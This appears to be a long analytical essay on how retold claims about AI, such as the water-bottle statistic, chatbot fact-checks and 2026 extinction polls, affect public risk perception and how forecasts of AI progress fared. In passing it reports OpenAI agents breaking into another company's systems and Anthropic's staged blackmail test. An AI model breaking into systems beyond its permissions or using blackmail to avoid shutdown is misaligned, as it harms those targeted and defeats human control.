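*Community Notes Reduce Engagement with and Diffusion of False Information Online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) estimated that reposts fell by about 46 percent after a note appeared, but by only about 12 percent over a post's whole lifetime. Dividing 12 by 46 suggests that roughly three-quarters of the reposts came before the note. An earlier study of the system's launch, *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (Chuai, Tian and colleagues, 2024), found no significant drop in overall engagement with misleading posts and suggested that the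 notes came too late. The two results are compatible, since a note can greatly reduce later reposts even if most of the spread has already happened. Neither study measured whether readers changed their minds.

One proposed note disputed a post's figure for ChatGPT's water use as "likely far too high", because the closest source gave a 500 mL bottle for 20 to 50 questions. Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note Rating* (2025) preserves the note's text and one participant's vote. On 8 January 2025, that participant marked the note "not helpful", calling it incorrect and unnecessary and its sources unreliable and irrelevant.

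The note was probably right, but its evidence was weak. It relied on an environmental website instead of the research paper, and the figure matches the early estimates for GPT-3. If the post used the *Washington Post*'s estimate for GPT-4, the rater had some reason to call the source irrelevant. One vote doesn't decide whether X displays a note.

### The bottle of water after its correction

People disputed the bottle figure almost as soon as it became famous. Goedecke did so in *Talking to ChatGPT costs 5ml of water, not 500ml* in about October 2024, a month after the *Post*'s article, but he traced the statistic to the GPT-3 paper. The following May, Gilbert (2025) wrote in *Is ChatGPT bad for the environment?*, published for the University of Cambridge, that much of the public debate about such statistics missed crucial context. He had seen the claim as "a full conversation" using a bottle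 of water.

Others kept repeating the claim after Snopes published its explainer in January 2025. Masley's list includes Business Energy UK on 22 January 2026, *Newsweek* on 11 February and Katie Couric Media on 27 February. The Indiana Geological and Water Survey's undated information sheet, *The Real Water Cost of Artificial Intelligence*, says that "a single conversation" uses 16.9 ounces of water, which is one bottle, and advises readers to avoid AI if possible.

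Ren called his estimate outdated in May 2026. Articles from the following weeks treated the subject in very different ways:

- On 13 June, Fadilpasic (2026), in *ChatGPT Just Writing An Email Is Consuming Far More Water*, ran under a headline that fits 519 mL much better than Ren's new figure of 15 mL.
- On 18 June, Space Daily's *We tend to think of AI as a software problem* (2026) repeated in its headline that a 100-word email "has been estimated to require roughly a bottle's worth of water". The headline included the water used for electricity generation but omitted the model and the year.
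- On 1 July, the same site published *AI feels weightless, but it's thirsty*, which gave the older estimate with its conditions: GPT-3, 10 to 50 replies per bottle, and wide variation by location.
- On 21 July, Bateman and Masley (2026), in *Is AI as Bad for the Environment as Everyone Thinks?*, warned under the headline that the statistic "may not live up to scrutiny".
- On 25 July, Kiran Journals (2026), in *Why is ChatGPT drinking bottles of fresh water to answer your questions*, put the bottles back in a Space Daily headline.

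Writers kept repeating the bottle figure after Ren, its author, had corrected it, but this is a different failure from continued influence because they may never have seen the correction. Ren made it in private emails, which a blogger and later a small news site published. A list of articles also doesn't show how common the claim still is, since critics and researchers looked for repetitions and had less reason to record writers who quietly dropped the figure.

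Sentient Media's *Everyone's Talking About ChatGPT's Water Use* identifies the source of Ren's energy figure for GPT-4, which earlier critics didn't know. Ren told the site that he took the figure from EcoLogits, a public calculator, as it stood in mid-2024. He therefore probably didn't make the sixfold error that Masley suspected, of counting all of GPT-4's parameters. Masley's conclusion that the figure was far too high doesn't depend on that error, but anyone who now repeats his full explanation is probably spreading a mistake.

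EcoLogits now estimates 6.11 mL, about a teaspoon, for an email written with ChatGPT 5.5. Ren attributes the change to "methodological changes and newer data sources", and says it is broadly consistent with Google's reported efficiency gains. If changes in method account for part of the fall, the original estimate was partly wrong from the start, not just outdated.

### Chatbots as fact-checkers

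People increasingly ask a chatbot whether a claim is true. Three tests with very different designs show how well that has worked:

| Test | Systems | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact, 2023 | Free version of ChatGPT | Rate 40 claims PolitiFact had already rated | Same rating for half |
| EBU and BBC, 2025 | ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity | Answer questions about the news | Significant problem in 45% of answers |
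| Full Fact, 2026 | ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models | Assess claims just before Full Fact published its checks | 39 major errors, number of questions not given |

*Can ChatGPT fact-check?* (Abels, 2023) describes PolitiFact's test of a chatbot that had no information from after September 2021 and couldn't search the web. The chatbot was rarely completely wrong. It rated False a claim that George Washington had required smallpox vaccinations, because vaccines did not yet exist. PolitiFact had rated the claim Mostly True because it counted an older form of inoculation. Such cases reflect disagreement about how literally to read a claim as much as error. With only 40 claims, an observed agreement rate of 50 percent is also compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 35 to 65 percent.

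The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran a much larger study, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context and the separation of fact from opinion. They found major accuracy problems in 20 percent of answers, serious sourcing problems in 31 percent, and at least one significant problem of any kind in 45 percent. Because the last figure covers every kind of problem, it would be wrong to report that chatbots get the news wrong 45 percent of the time. The sourcing problems matter most to someone tracing a claim about AI, because they need the chatbot to identify the original document correctly.

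Full Fact began its trial in February 2026. Reporters drafted a neutral question about each claim they were checking and put it to five models just before publishing and again afterwards. The 39 major errors came from the first five months. Full Fact doesn't say how many questions it asked, so readers can't calculate an error rate or tell whether 39 is high or low.

Full Fact's list has 39 entries, 33 from before publication and six from after, but many name several models, so 39 isn't the number of wrong answers either. The 33 earlier entries contain 60 wrong answers. Grok gave 23 of them, ChatGPT nine and the three Gemini models 28. The newest Gemini model, 3.1 Pro, gave seven, and the two older ones gave ten and eleven. Most of the errors were about pictures and videos, such as an AI-generated image of a broken aeroplane window that three models called real. None were about what AI can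 do or what it costs.

Google objected that Full Fact had used outdated models through a developer channel, and said Gemini's website "consistently debunked" the same claims when Google retested them. But Google ran the retest after Full Fact had contacted it, when Full Fact's own articles were already online for Gemini to find, so the retest can't show what users would have read when the claims were new. OpenAI's objection is stronger. Full Fact had given the models links to social media posts rather than the images and videos themselves, so the models may have given some answers without being able to see the content.

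After Full Fact published its articles, several models gave corrected answers, but these often cited the articles and so were not independent confirmation. Five of the six later errors were old ones that persisted in at least one model. The sixth was introduced by a correction: Grok's earlier answer had included a made-up quote from Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, and its corrected answer included the false claim that he was not the mayor.

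## How secondhand claims affect perceived risk

A claim about AI can change what people believe, how much they worry, and what they do or want their government to do. These effects don't always go together. In a poll of 3,008 registered US voters from 29 May to 3 June 2026, 27 percent thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

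Long before chatbots, researchers developed two accounts of risk amplification, the growth of perceived risk as information about a danger passes through media, institutions and conversation.

### The social amplification of risk

Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) wrote *The Social Amplification of Risk* to explain why dangers that experts consider minor sometimes cause strong public reactions. One of their examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. The radioactivity it released will probably kill nobody, but the accident led to stricter regulation, reduced the operation of reactors worldwide and turned more people against nuclear power.

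The framework treats everyone who passes on information about a risk as an "amplification station" that can strengthen some parts of a message and weaken others. Stations include scientists, journalists, activist groups, public agencies and circles of friends. Kasperson and colleagues propose seven steps:

1. People filter the information and ignore most of it.
2. They work out what the rest means.
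3. They draw conclusions, often using mental shortcuts.
4. They attach social values to it, such as distrust of big business.
5. They talk it over with their peers.
6. They decide whether to tolerate the risk or do something about it.
7. They act, alone or in groups.

These responses have their own consequences, such as lost sales, new regulations or distrust of other technologies. News coverage of those consequences can then prompt further responses. After Jacob Coxon's warning in September 2026, for example, lawmakers called for action, which gave reporters another story about AI risk.

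The same steps can also make a risk seem smaller, which Kasperson and colleagues call attenuation. They cite the public's low interest in the well-documented dangers of smoking, indoor radon and driving without a seat belt.

The main criticism of the framework is that it isn't clear what gets amplified. News coverage may be out of proportion to a risk, or the risk itself may grow. According to a commentary from the James Hutton Institute, a Scottish research centre, critics have raised this question from the outset. Kasperson and colleagues deny that there is a "true" risk which society distorts, but without one it is hard to say that people worry too much or too little.

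In practice, researchers compare public reactions with experts' assessments. That works for radon, but experts disagree widely about the risk of extinction from AI. The same public reaction may look alarmed compared with the superforecasters' median estimate of 0.38 percent by 2100 but complacent compared with Evan Hubinger's estimate of 10 percent within a decade.

The framework also yields few firm predictions. A rise in worry counts as amplification and a fall as attenuation, so neither could prove it wrong. Kasperson and colleagues acknowledged that it was a "fledgling conceptual framework" and not a finished theory.

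### Availability cascades

In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), Kuran and Sunstein describe a more specific mechanism that depends on the availability heuristic, people's habit of judging how likely something is by how easily they can think of examples. A striking event usually starts the process, and two kinds of social influence keep it going.

In an informational cascade, people who know little about a subject adopt the belief that others seem to hold. In a reputational cascade, people say what they think their group approves of, whatever they privately believe. Either way, as more people express the belief, examples become easier to remember and the belief seems more plausible to the next person.

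An invented case shows how sensible people can go wrong together. People judge one after another whether a new AI model is dangerous, and at the start both answers are equally likely. Each person has a private clue that is right two times in three and hears every earlier verdict. Anyone whose evidence is evenly balanced goes by their own clue. If the first two people say "dangerous", a third person whose clue points to "safe" should still agree with them, because the odds of danger are:

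2 × 2 × ½ = 2 to 1

Everyone who follows is in the same position, so thousands of people may repeat the verdict of the first two. If the first two disagree, their clues cancel out and the process starts again with the next pair. The first pair to agree is wrong with a probability of:

(1/3)² ÷ ((1/3)² + (2/3)²) = 1/5

If a hundred people had each reported their own clue, the majority would almost certainly have been right. Nobody in the cascade reasoned badly, and Kuran and Sunstein stress that joining a cascade can be rational.

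In cascade theory, people with good private information are likely to resist a cascade, and a cascade can stay within one region, social group or circle of activists. It therefore predicts sudden shifts in opinion after a striking event, similar opinions within a group and large differences between groups. If concern for reputation is the main force, people should also sound more alarmed in public than in an anonymous survey.

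Kuran and Sunstein use the term "availability entrepreneurs" for people who try to start cascades to advance an agenda. Their motives can be selfish or altruistic, and their campaigns can do good by drawing attention to a neglected problem. Coxon and Donald Trump, who has called AI risk a hoax in his posts, arguably both fit the description, but we can't tell from the label which of them is right.

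To limit the harm, Kuran and Sunstein would shield civil servants from sudden public demands and give people an accessible scientific database of risks. *Availability cascades*, a short online essay, sets out a democratic objection to leaving such decisions to technical experts. If people think death by shark attack is worse than death in a car crash, a government may be right to spend more on preventing shark deaths. This is a fair defence of people's values but not of their factual mistakes. Someone may reasonably dread extinction more than other causes of death and still be wrong to believe that an Air Force drone attacked its operator.

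A cascade is also hard to distinguish from ordinary learning. When evidence of a real danger comes to light, people talk about it more and come to agree, just as they do in a cascade. Opinion polls alone aren't enough to tell which has happened.

### An experiment with headlines about catastrophe

Critics often argue that warnings about extinction distract people from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and misinformation. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, reported in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025). They showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasized its benefits.

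The catastrophic headlines increased people's concern about catastrophic risks but did not reduce their concern about immediate harms. Participants worried much more about the immediate harms than about catastrophe. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll taken after the warnings of September 2026, found a similar order of priorities. In it, 52 percent of Americans were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent about AI agents doing so on their own.

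Hoes and Gilardi controlled which headlines people saw, so their result is good evidence that a message can raise worry. But reading a few headlines in a survey is very different from hearing a claim from friends and colleagues for weeks, which is how both theories predict most of the amplification happens. Participants in Moussaïd and colleagues' retelling chains did talk to each other, but about an antibacterial agent. Hoes and Gilardi also compared headlines on different subjects rather than accurate and distorted reports of the same claim, so the experiments can't show how much extra worry distortion causes.

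### The polls of September 2026

Coxon's post of 8 September and his colleagues' replies created something close to a natural experiment, because millions of people heard about the warnings within days. Five polls soon measured public opinion. Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported one conducted for Politico. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) and Lange's Reuters story *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (2026) each reported another. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported The Economist's poll, and an AP-NORC poll followed in AP's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026).

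The table lists them alongside Jain's poll and YouGov (2026), a poll from May. The questions are paraphrased except for the words in quotation marks.

| Poll | Date in 2026 | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov for The Economist | 9–11 May | Pace of AI development | 71% too fast |
| Jain | 29 May–3 June | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
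| Public First for Politico | 13–15 September | Risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 17% "almost certain", 20% "significant", 26% moderate |
| CBS News | Published 18 September | Worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people | Most people worried |
| Reuters/Ipsos | 17–20 September | AI's impact on society | 39% negative |
| YouGov for The Economist | 18–21 September | Seriousness of AI risks | Very serious: 53% of Democrats, 45% of Independents, 29% of Republicans |
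| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September | Concern that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival" | 38% very, 35% somewhat concerned |
| AP-NORC | Published 8 October | Pace of AI development | 64% "too fast" |

The three pollsters asked different questions, so the rise in the table from 27 percent in June to 63 percent in mid-September and 73 percent at the end of the month may not reflect a change in opinion. Someone who thought all year that AI had a 5 percent chance of destroying humanity could truthfully tell Jain's pollsters that extinction was not likely, Politico's that the risk was moderate and Quinnipiac's that she was very concerned. If everyone thought and answered as she did, the three polls would give 0, 100 and 100 percent without anyone changing their mind.

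"Likely" normally means a probability above one half. "Moderate risk" has no agreed number, and it may combine how probable an event is with how bad it would be. "Concerned" describes a feeling, and a commenter in the forum discussion *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it* points out that it is ambiguous in polls about extinction. Some people may report how worried they are, given how probable they think extinction is, while others may only mean that it would be terrible.

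Comparing similar questions from different pollsters can also mislead, because pollsters draw their samples differently and offer different answer choices. The drop from YouGov's 71 percent in May to AP-NORC's 64 percent in October doesn't necessarily mean that the warnings made people less alarmed about the pace of AI. YouGov's results for "too fast", "about right" and "too slowly" add up to 100 percent, with nobody unsure. A poll that lets people say they don't know will usually get lower figures for the other answers.

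Poll results also become secondhand claims. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reported Politico's figures correctly in the text, but the headline described people who saw "at least a moderate risk" as terrified. Only 37 percent had called the risk significant or almost certain, and 22 percent thought it very small or nonexistent. Such a headline can lead readers to believe that most people are terrified, which is the kind of cue that drives an informational cascade.

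### What changed when pollsters repeated a question

Surveys can show a change in opinion only if they ask a question in the same words before and after an event. Our World in Data notes that such data on AI are rare because most surveys measure opinion at a single point in time.

Lange reports the best short-term comparison. The share of Americans who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36 percent in August to 39 percent in September, the highest since Reuters/Ipsos began asking in March. The September poll had 1,277 respondents. If the August sample was about as large, the true change could be anywhere from a 1-point fall to a 7-point rise. Quinnipiac found little change between March and September in whether people expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, with 53 percent expecting more harm.

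The warnings therefore don't seem to have greatly changed people's general opinion of AI within a few weeks. Neither question mentioned extinction, so the results don't show whether more people came to fear it.

Even a clear rise would be hard to attribute to the warnings. Americans had learned over the summer that OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems. By 12 September Dario Amodei had called on American AI companies to slow down together, and Elon Musk and Sam Altman supported him. Trump was dismissing the danger, and midterm candidates were arguing about data centres. In Lange's poll, 69 percent had followed the news about companies calling for a slowdown and more oversight, which means many respondents had heard several of these messages.

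YouGov has the longest series of polls about extinction itself. It asks how concerned people are, if at all, that AI might "cause the end of the human race on Earth". In the first large poll, of 20,810 US adults in 2023, 46 percent were very or somewhat concerned. The figure was 43 percent on 20 November that year (YouGov, 2023), 37 percent in March 2025, and 43 percent again in June (YouGov, 2025).

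Concern rose in 2025 after Anthropic reported the staged blackmail test and Amodei made his prediction about entry-level jobs, both in May. The timing is compatible with these events having raised concern, but concern only returned to its level of late 2023.

The average doesn't show how liberals and conservatives have diverged. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern rose from 42 percent of liberals in 2023 to 61 percent in 2026, while among conservatives it went from 45 to 44 percent. Liberals had been slightly less likely than conservatives to be concerned and are now 17 points more likely. Some or all of these answers may predate Coxon's post, so they aren't evidence of its effect.

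Kuran and Sunstein would expect a cascade within a group to raise concern on one side only. But liberals may also have become warier of AI because a president they oppose promotes it, and conservatives may have heard as many warnings but discounted them because they support him. The group of people who call themselves liberal has also changed somewhat since 2023.

The size of the partisan divide depends on the question. In Politico's poll, 70 percent of Kamala Harris's voters and 60 percent of Trump's saw at least a moderate risk, a gap of 10 points. In The Economist's poll, the gap between Democrats and Republicans who called AI's risks very serious was 24 points. Many Republicans may accept that a risk exists without considering it very serious.

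Worry may also be growing in Britain. In the week of the warnings, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* described a similar trend there, though it may have begun before the warnings.

Answers to YouGov's extinction question may partly reflect unease about technology in general. When YouGov asked Americans in early 2026 about "a technology" ending the human race, without naming AI, 41 percent were concerned, which is close to the earlier figures for AI.

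### Society's risk and one's own

Several other survey questions were first asked in 2023 or earlier. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned or more excited. Gallup (2026) asks whether AI does more harm than good. YouGov (2026) repeated a question about people's own jobs in a survey of 1,099 adult citizens from 31 March to 2 April.

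| Answer | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited (Pew) | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | | | 40% | | 31% | 39% |
| Concerned about losing one's own job, hours or pay to AI (YouGov, workers) | | | 35% | 35%, 34% | 35% | 36% |

Pew changed the wording slightly after 2021. The big jump came between December 2022 and the summer of 2023. During that period ChatGPT became popular, and the claim about half of AI researchers, the drone story and Matt Clifford's interview circulated. Secondhand claims may have contributed to the jump, but so may people's first experience of a capable chatbot.

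For the next three years the figure hardly moved, although alarming stories about AI kept appearing. If every story had added even a little lasting worry, the figure should have risen. People may get used to the stories, or reassuring news and useful products may offset them. Worry could also have grown more intense without changing the figure, since someone who goes from uneasy to frightened gives the same answer to the question.

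Workers' concern about their own jobs barely changed. But over part of the same period, the share of Americans who expected AI to lead to fewer jobs nationwide over the next 20 years rose from 64 percent in August 2024 to 71 percent in June 2026, according to Pew.

YouGov's 2026 survey found a similar divide. Forty-six percent of respondents expected AI to affect society negatively, but only 28 percent expected it to affect their own lives negatively. Sixty-one percent thought AI would affect society a lot, compared with 19 percent who thought it would affect them a lot.

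We would expect this pattern if secondhand claims mainly shape how people see society, while people judge their own prospects by what they see at work and at home. But the pattern isn't proof, because people tend to be optimistic about themselves on many subjects.

Frequent users are more optimistic about AI. In YouGov's June 2025 survey, 51 percent of people who used AI at least weekly expected it to have a positive effect on society, and 27 percent expected a negative one. Among all Americans, 26 percent expected a positive effect and 47 percent a negative one. Using AI may reassure people, but those who dislike it are also less likely to use it.

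### Beliefs that can be checked

Worry has no correct value, whereas a belief about what AI can do or how much water it uses can be right or wrong. YouGov's 2026 survey comes closest to testing such beliefs. It asked people to compare AI with professionals at 22 tasks, now and in ten years. The table gives the share who rated AI somewhat or much better:

| Task | Now | In ten years |
|---|---|---|
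| Translating languages | 47% | 45% |
| Creating software | 34% | 37% |
| Conducting scientific research | 26% | 28% |
| Diagnosing medical conditions | 22% | 31% |
| Driving cars | 14% | 22% |
| Performing surgery | 14% | 21% |

Each person rated 15 randomly chosen tasks, so about 750 people answered each question, and differences of less than about 4 points could be due to chance. So on average, people expected almost no change in research, software or translation over a decade.

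For research, events soon counted against that expectation. In May an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, and in November Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematics is only one part of research, and Alpöge guided much of the work on the Riemann proof, so the 39 percent who rated AI worse than professional researchers in April weren't necessarily wrong about research as a whole. But their answers don't suggest that retellings had convinced the public of AI's superhuman abilities. The same people may hold both the exaggerated fears and the underestimates, since someone can doubt today's AI and still fear a future system.

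Surveys about the environment mostly measure concern. EPIC's *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI*, from the University of Chicago's energy policy institute, reports that Americans worried more about AI's environmental impact than about that of other industries. Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026) describes a Quinnipiac poll from March in which 65 percent opposed an AI data centre in their community. People's reasons included electricity costs (72 percent) and water use (64 percent).

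Neither result measures how much water people think AI uses. Some residents may have a sound argument for opposing a data centre, such as that it could need most of the town's spare supply on a hot day, while others rely on the inaccurate figure of a bottle of water per email. To tell them apart, a pollster would have to ask for an amount and compare the answers with an estimate such as Shaolei Ren's 15 mL per prompt.

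### From worry to votes, rules and habits

Voters in Jain's poll who thought AI would probably end humanity were only slightly more likely than other voters to name AI as one of their top two political issues. About 7 percent of them did, compared with about 5 percent of everyone else. Those who thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two made up a quarter of all voters, and those who included it made up about 2 percent.

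Jain's headline that these voters "don't care" goes too far, because an issue ranked third can still matter a great deal. Voters may also have had the distant future in mind or doubted that politicians could help, and some may have quickly answered a question they had never considered.

Support for regulation is much broader than belief in extinction, and it was high before the warnings. In YouGov's survey that spring, 75 percent wanted more regulation of AI. In September, Quinnipiac found that 86 percent supported independent safety standards for AI companies, even if the standards slowed development. The two questions differ too much for the results to show an increase. Because even an unlikely disaster can justify precautions, this support also doesn't show that most people expect a catastrophe.

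Support for stopping AI development depends heavily on the options a poll offers. When Politico's poll offered a choice between pausing and continuing development, 48 percent chose to pause and 31 percent chose to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30 percent wanted to stop until experts could evaluate the safety of powerful systems, while 47 percent preferred to slow down. A campaigner could accurately quote either 48 or 30 percent as the level of support for a halt.

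People can take a warning seriously without trusting the companies behind it. Quinnipiac found that 74 percent of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Yet in Politico's poll, about half thought that AI leaders who warned of human extinction meant it, and 26 percent considered the warnings marketing.

Worry hasn't stopped people from using AI. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) found that Americans were using AI more while their views of it were getting worse. Many people use it because their job requires it or because it saves time, and giving up a chatbot would do nothing to prevent the disasters they read about.

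## Whether secondhand claims make public judgment less calibrated

Polls can show how worried people are, but a worried person may be judging AI well or badly. The case that secondhand claims have made public judgment worse rests on four premises:

1. People form their views of AI risk from secondhand claims.
2. Retelling distorts those claims.
3. The distortions lean one way, so they don't cancel out.
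4. People's beliefs follow the claims they hear.

If all four hold, the public's average estimate will be wrong in a predictable direction. Individuals can become less accurate even if the distortions don't lean. Suppose claims of some kind prove true 70 percent of the time. Half the public has heard inflated reports and gives such claims 90 percent, and the other half has heard dismissive ones and gives them 50. The average is exactly right, but everyone's expected Brier score is 0.04 worse than it could be:

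(0.9 − 0.7)² = (0.5 − 0.7)² = 0.04

### Testing the premises

Nobody can observe the risk of extinction from AI or the water used to answer a prompt, so people have to rely on others for information about both. The more than a billion people who now use AI can judge for themselves how well it writes or translates, but that experience covers only part of the subject. Even specialists rely on what they read. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a regular survey, known as LEAP, of 339 experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public. One round asked how likely AI was to help solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), experts who gave high probabilities often cited a statement by Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, that his company was "close to solving"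 one. A sceptic cited the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, who had said AI was "very far away" from contributing anything serious.

The objection to the second premise is that many retellings are sound. In the health studies, most press releases did not exaggerate their causal claims. But careful organizations also make mistakes. Murphy and colleagues first reported that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The survey had asked what share of panelists would choose that description in 2030, so an expert could answer 23 percent while being certain that most panelists would not choose it. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs LEAP, changed the wording after readers pointed this out. Good Judgment complains in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that the institute's blog summary of a later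 round lost the nuance of the full report. Good Judgment had a stake in the answer, because it certifies superforecasters and the round had asked when AI would outperform them.

The weakest premise is that the distortions all lean one way. The bar exam percentile made AI look more capable, while the claim about failing pilot projects made it look less so. The bottle of water claim made its water use look higher, and the $5.6 million figure made it look cheaper. These errors can't cancel out because they concern different questions. Overestimating AI's water use, for example, doesn't make someone's view of its mathematical ability more accurate.

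The public expects less AI progress than experts do, which is the opposite of what we should see if hype dominated and people believed it. Murphy and colleagues asked both groups to predict the best score by 2030 on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems. The median expert predicted 75 percent, and the median member of the public predicted 50 percent. The best score had already reached about 41 percent by the end of 2025. Experts also expected AI to assist with 18 percent of US working hours in 2030, while the public expected 10 percent.

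The public may consider human extinction from AI more likely than AI researchers do. In one poll, about a quarter of voters thought it likely, while the median AI researcher puts the probability at 5 percent. These figures are not directly comparable, because the first is a share of voters and the second is a probability estimate. Nobody knows which group is closer to the truth.

Beliefs also may not follow claims closely. Headlines about catastrophe raised people's concern in experiments, but results in some polls barely changed over three years of such headlines. LEAP participants rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale in mid-2025 and again nine months later. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the average rose by 0.39 points among superforecasters, 0.20 among experts and 0.07 among the public. People who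 hardly respond to claims are protected from false ones but also learn little from true ones.

### Three views of where the error lies

Critics of hype think companies, campaigners and the press overstate both AI's power and its danger. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in the essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI, like electricity or the internet, may change a great deal, but over decades, because organizations have to adapt how they work before they benefit. They think utopian and catastrophic predictions both mistakenly treat AI as a new species instead of a tool. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, argues that well-funded activists and a press drawn to drama have made an extreme view of the danger look mainstream.

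Self-driving cars are a good example for the view that secondhand claims make public judgment less calibrated. Thais recalls that Elon Musk called the problem almost solved in 2015, and that Nvidia's chief executive said in 2017 that the technology was ready. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, self-driving cars provided 0.27 percent of US ride-hailing trips at the end of 2024.

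Others think that coverage understates how fast AI is improving and how worried many of its developers are. They can point out that AI progress has surprised even experts. METR measures an AI model's "time horizon", the length of task, counted in the time a human expert would need, at which the model's predicted success rate is 50 percent. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that METR estimates this by fitting a curve to the model's successes and failures. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon on software tasks would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, up from about five. Weeks later, a new Claude model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, wrote that her forecast already felt much too conservative. She also warned that the 12-hour estimate was noisy, with a 95 percent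 confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

These two groups disagree less about test scores than about what the scores mean. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which retells a story from *MIT Technology Review*, reports that models kept improving quickly on tasks whose answers a computer can check but did worse on work that takes judgment. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Kapoor told the magazine he wasn't surprised. The main disagreement is over whether, and how soon, success on checkable tasks will carry over to the rest of people's work.

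In *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued that AI-generated falsehoods would have modest effects, smaller than people fear. They reasoned that most people see little misinformation and those who consume a lot of it seek it out, so a larger supply would change little. Better fakes would also add little, because crude ones are already enough for people who want to believe them. Altay and Mercier have argued more generally that people are less gullible than commentators assume.

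This is a strong objection to the premise that beliefs follow claims, and the stable polls support it. But it applies best to fabricated news from marginal sources. The claims about the bottle of water, the failing pilots and "half of AI researchers" reached people through the *Washington Post*, *Fortune* and the *New York Times*, and readers didn't need to be gullible to trust those publications.

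### How forecasts of AI progress turned out

Once outcomes are known, forecasts can show whether well-informed people expected too much or too little, though not why. They still give a standard for judging the public's views that doesn't depend on who sounds sensible.

The largest test so far is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which 169 experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions about threats to humanity. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions with known answers. These are the average probabilities that each group had given to what AI went on to achieve:

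| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts gave each result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying the four ratios to get about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour would wrongly treat the results as independent, because the same advances in language models probably helped to produce all four. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

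The participants overestimated progress in green hydrogen and in removing carbon dioxide from the air, so they weren't gloomy about technology in general. They did far better than a sample of the educated public, but as individuals they couldn't beat a simple program that extended existing trends.

An earlier experiment, run by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt from 2021 to 2023, had a similar outcome. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on tests such as MATH. By the second year the AI experts' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters still underestimated progress.

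People who expected rapid progress did better in 2025. The website AI Digest collected forecasts from 421 people, mostly through its newsletter and posts on X. Half of them expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results at the end of the year:

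| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: software repairs | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity contests | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
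| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The revenue result is awkward for critics of hype because it reflects what customers pay rather than how models do on tests. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion instead of the true figure of about $6.4 billion. Even tripling the true figure would have given only $19.2 billion. The group also gave only a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons to "high", which OpenAI did. But the group overestimated how concerned the public would become.

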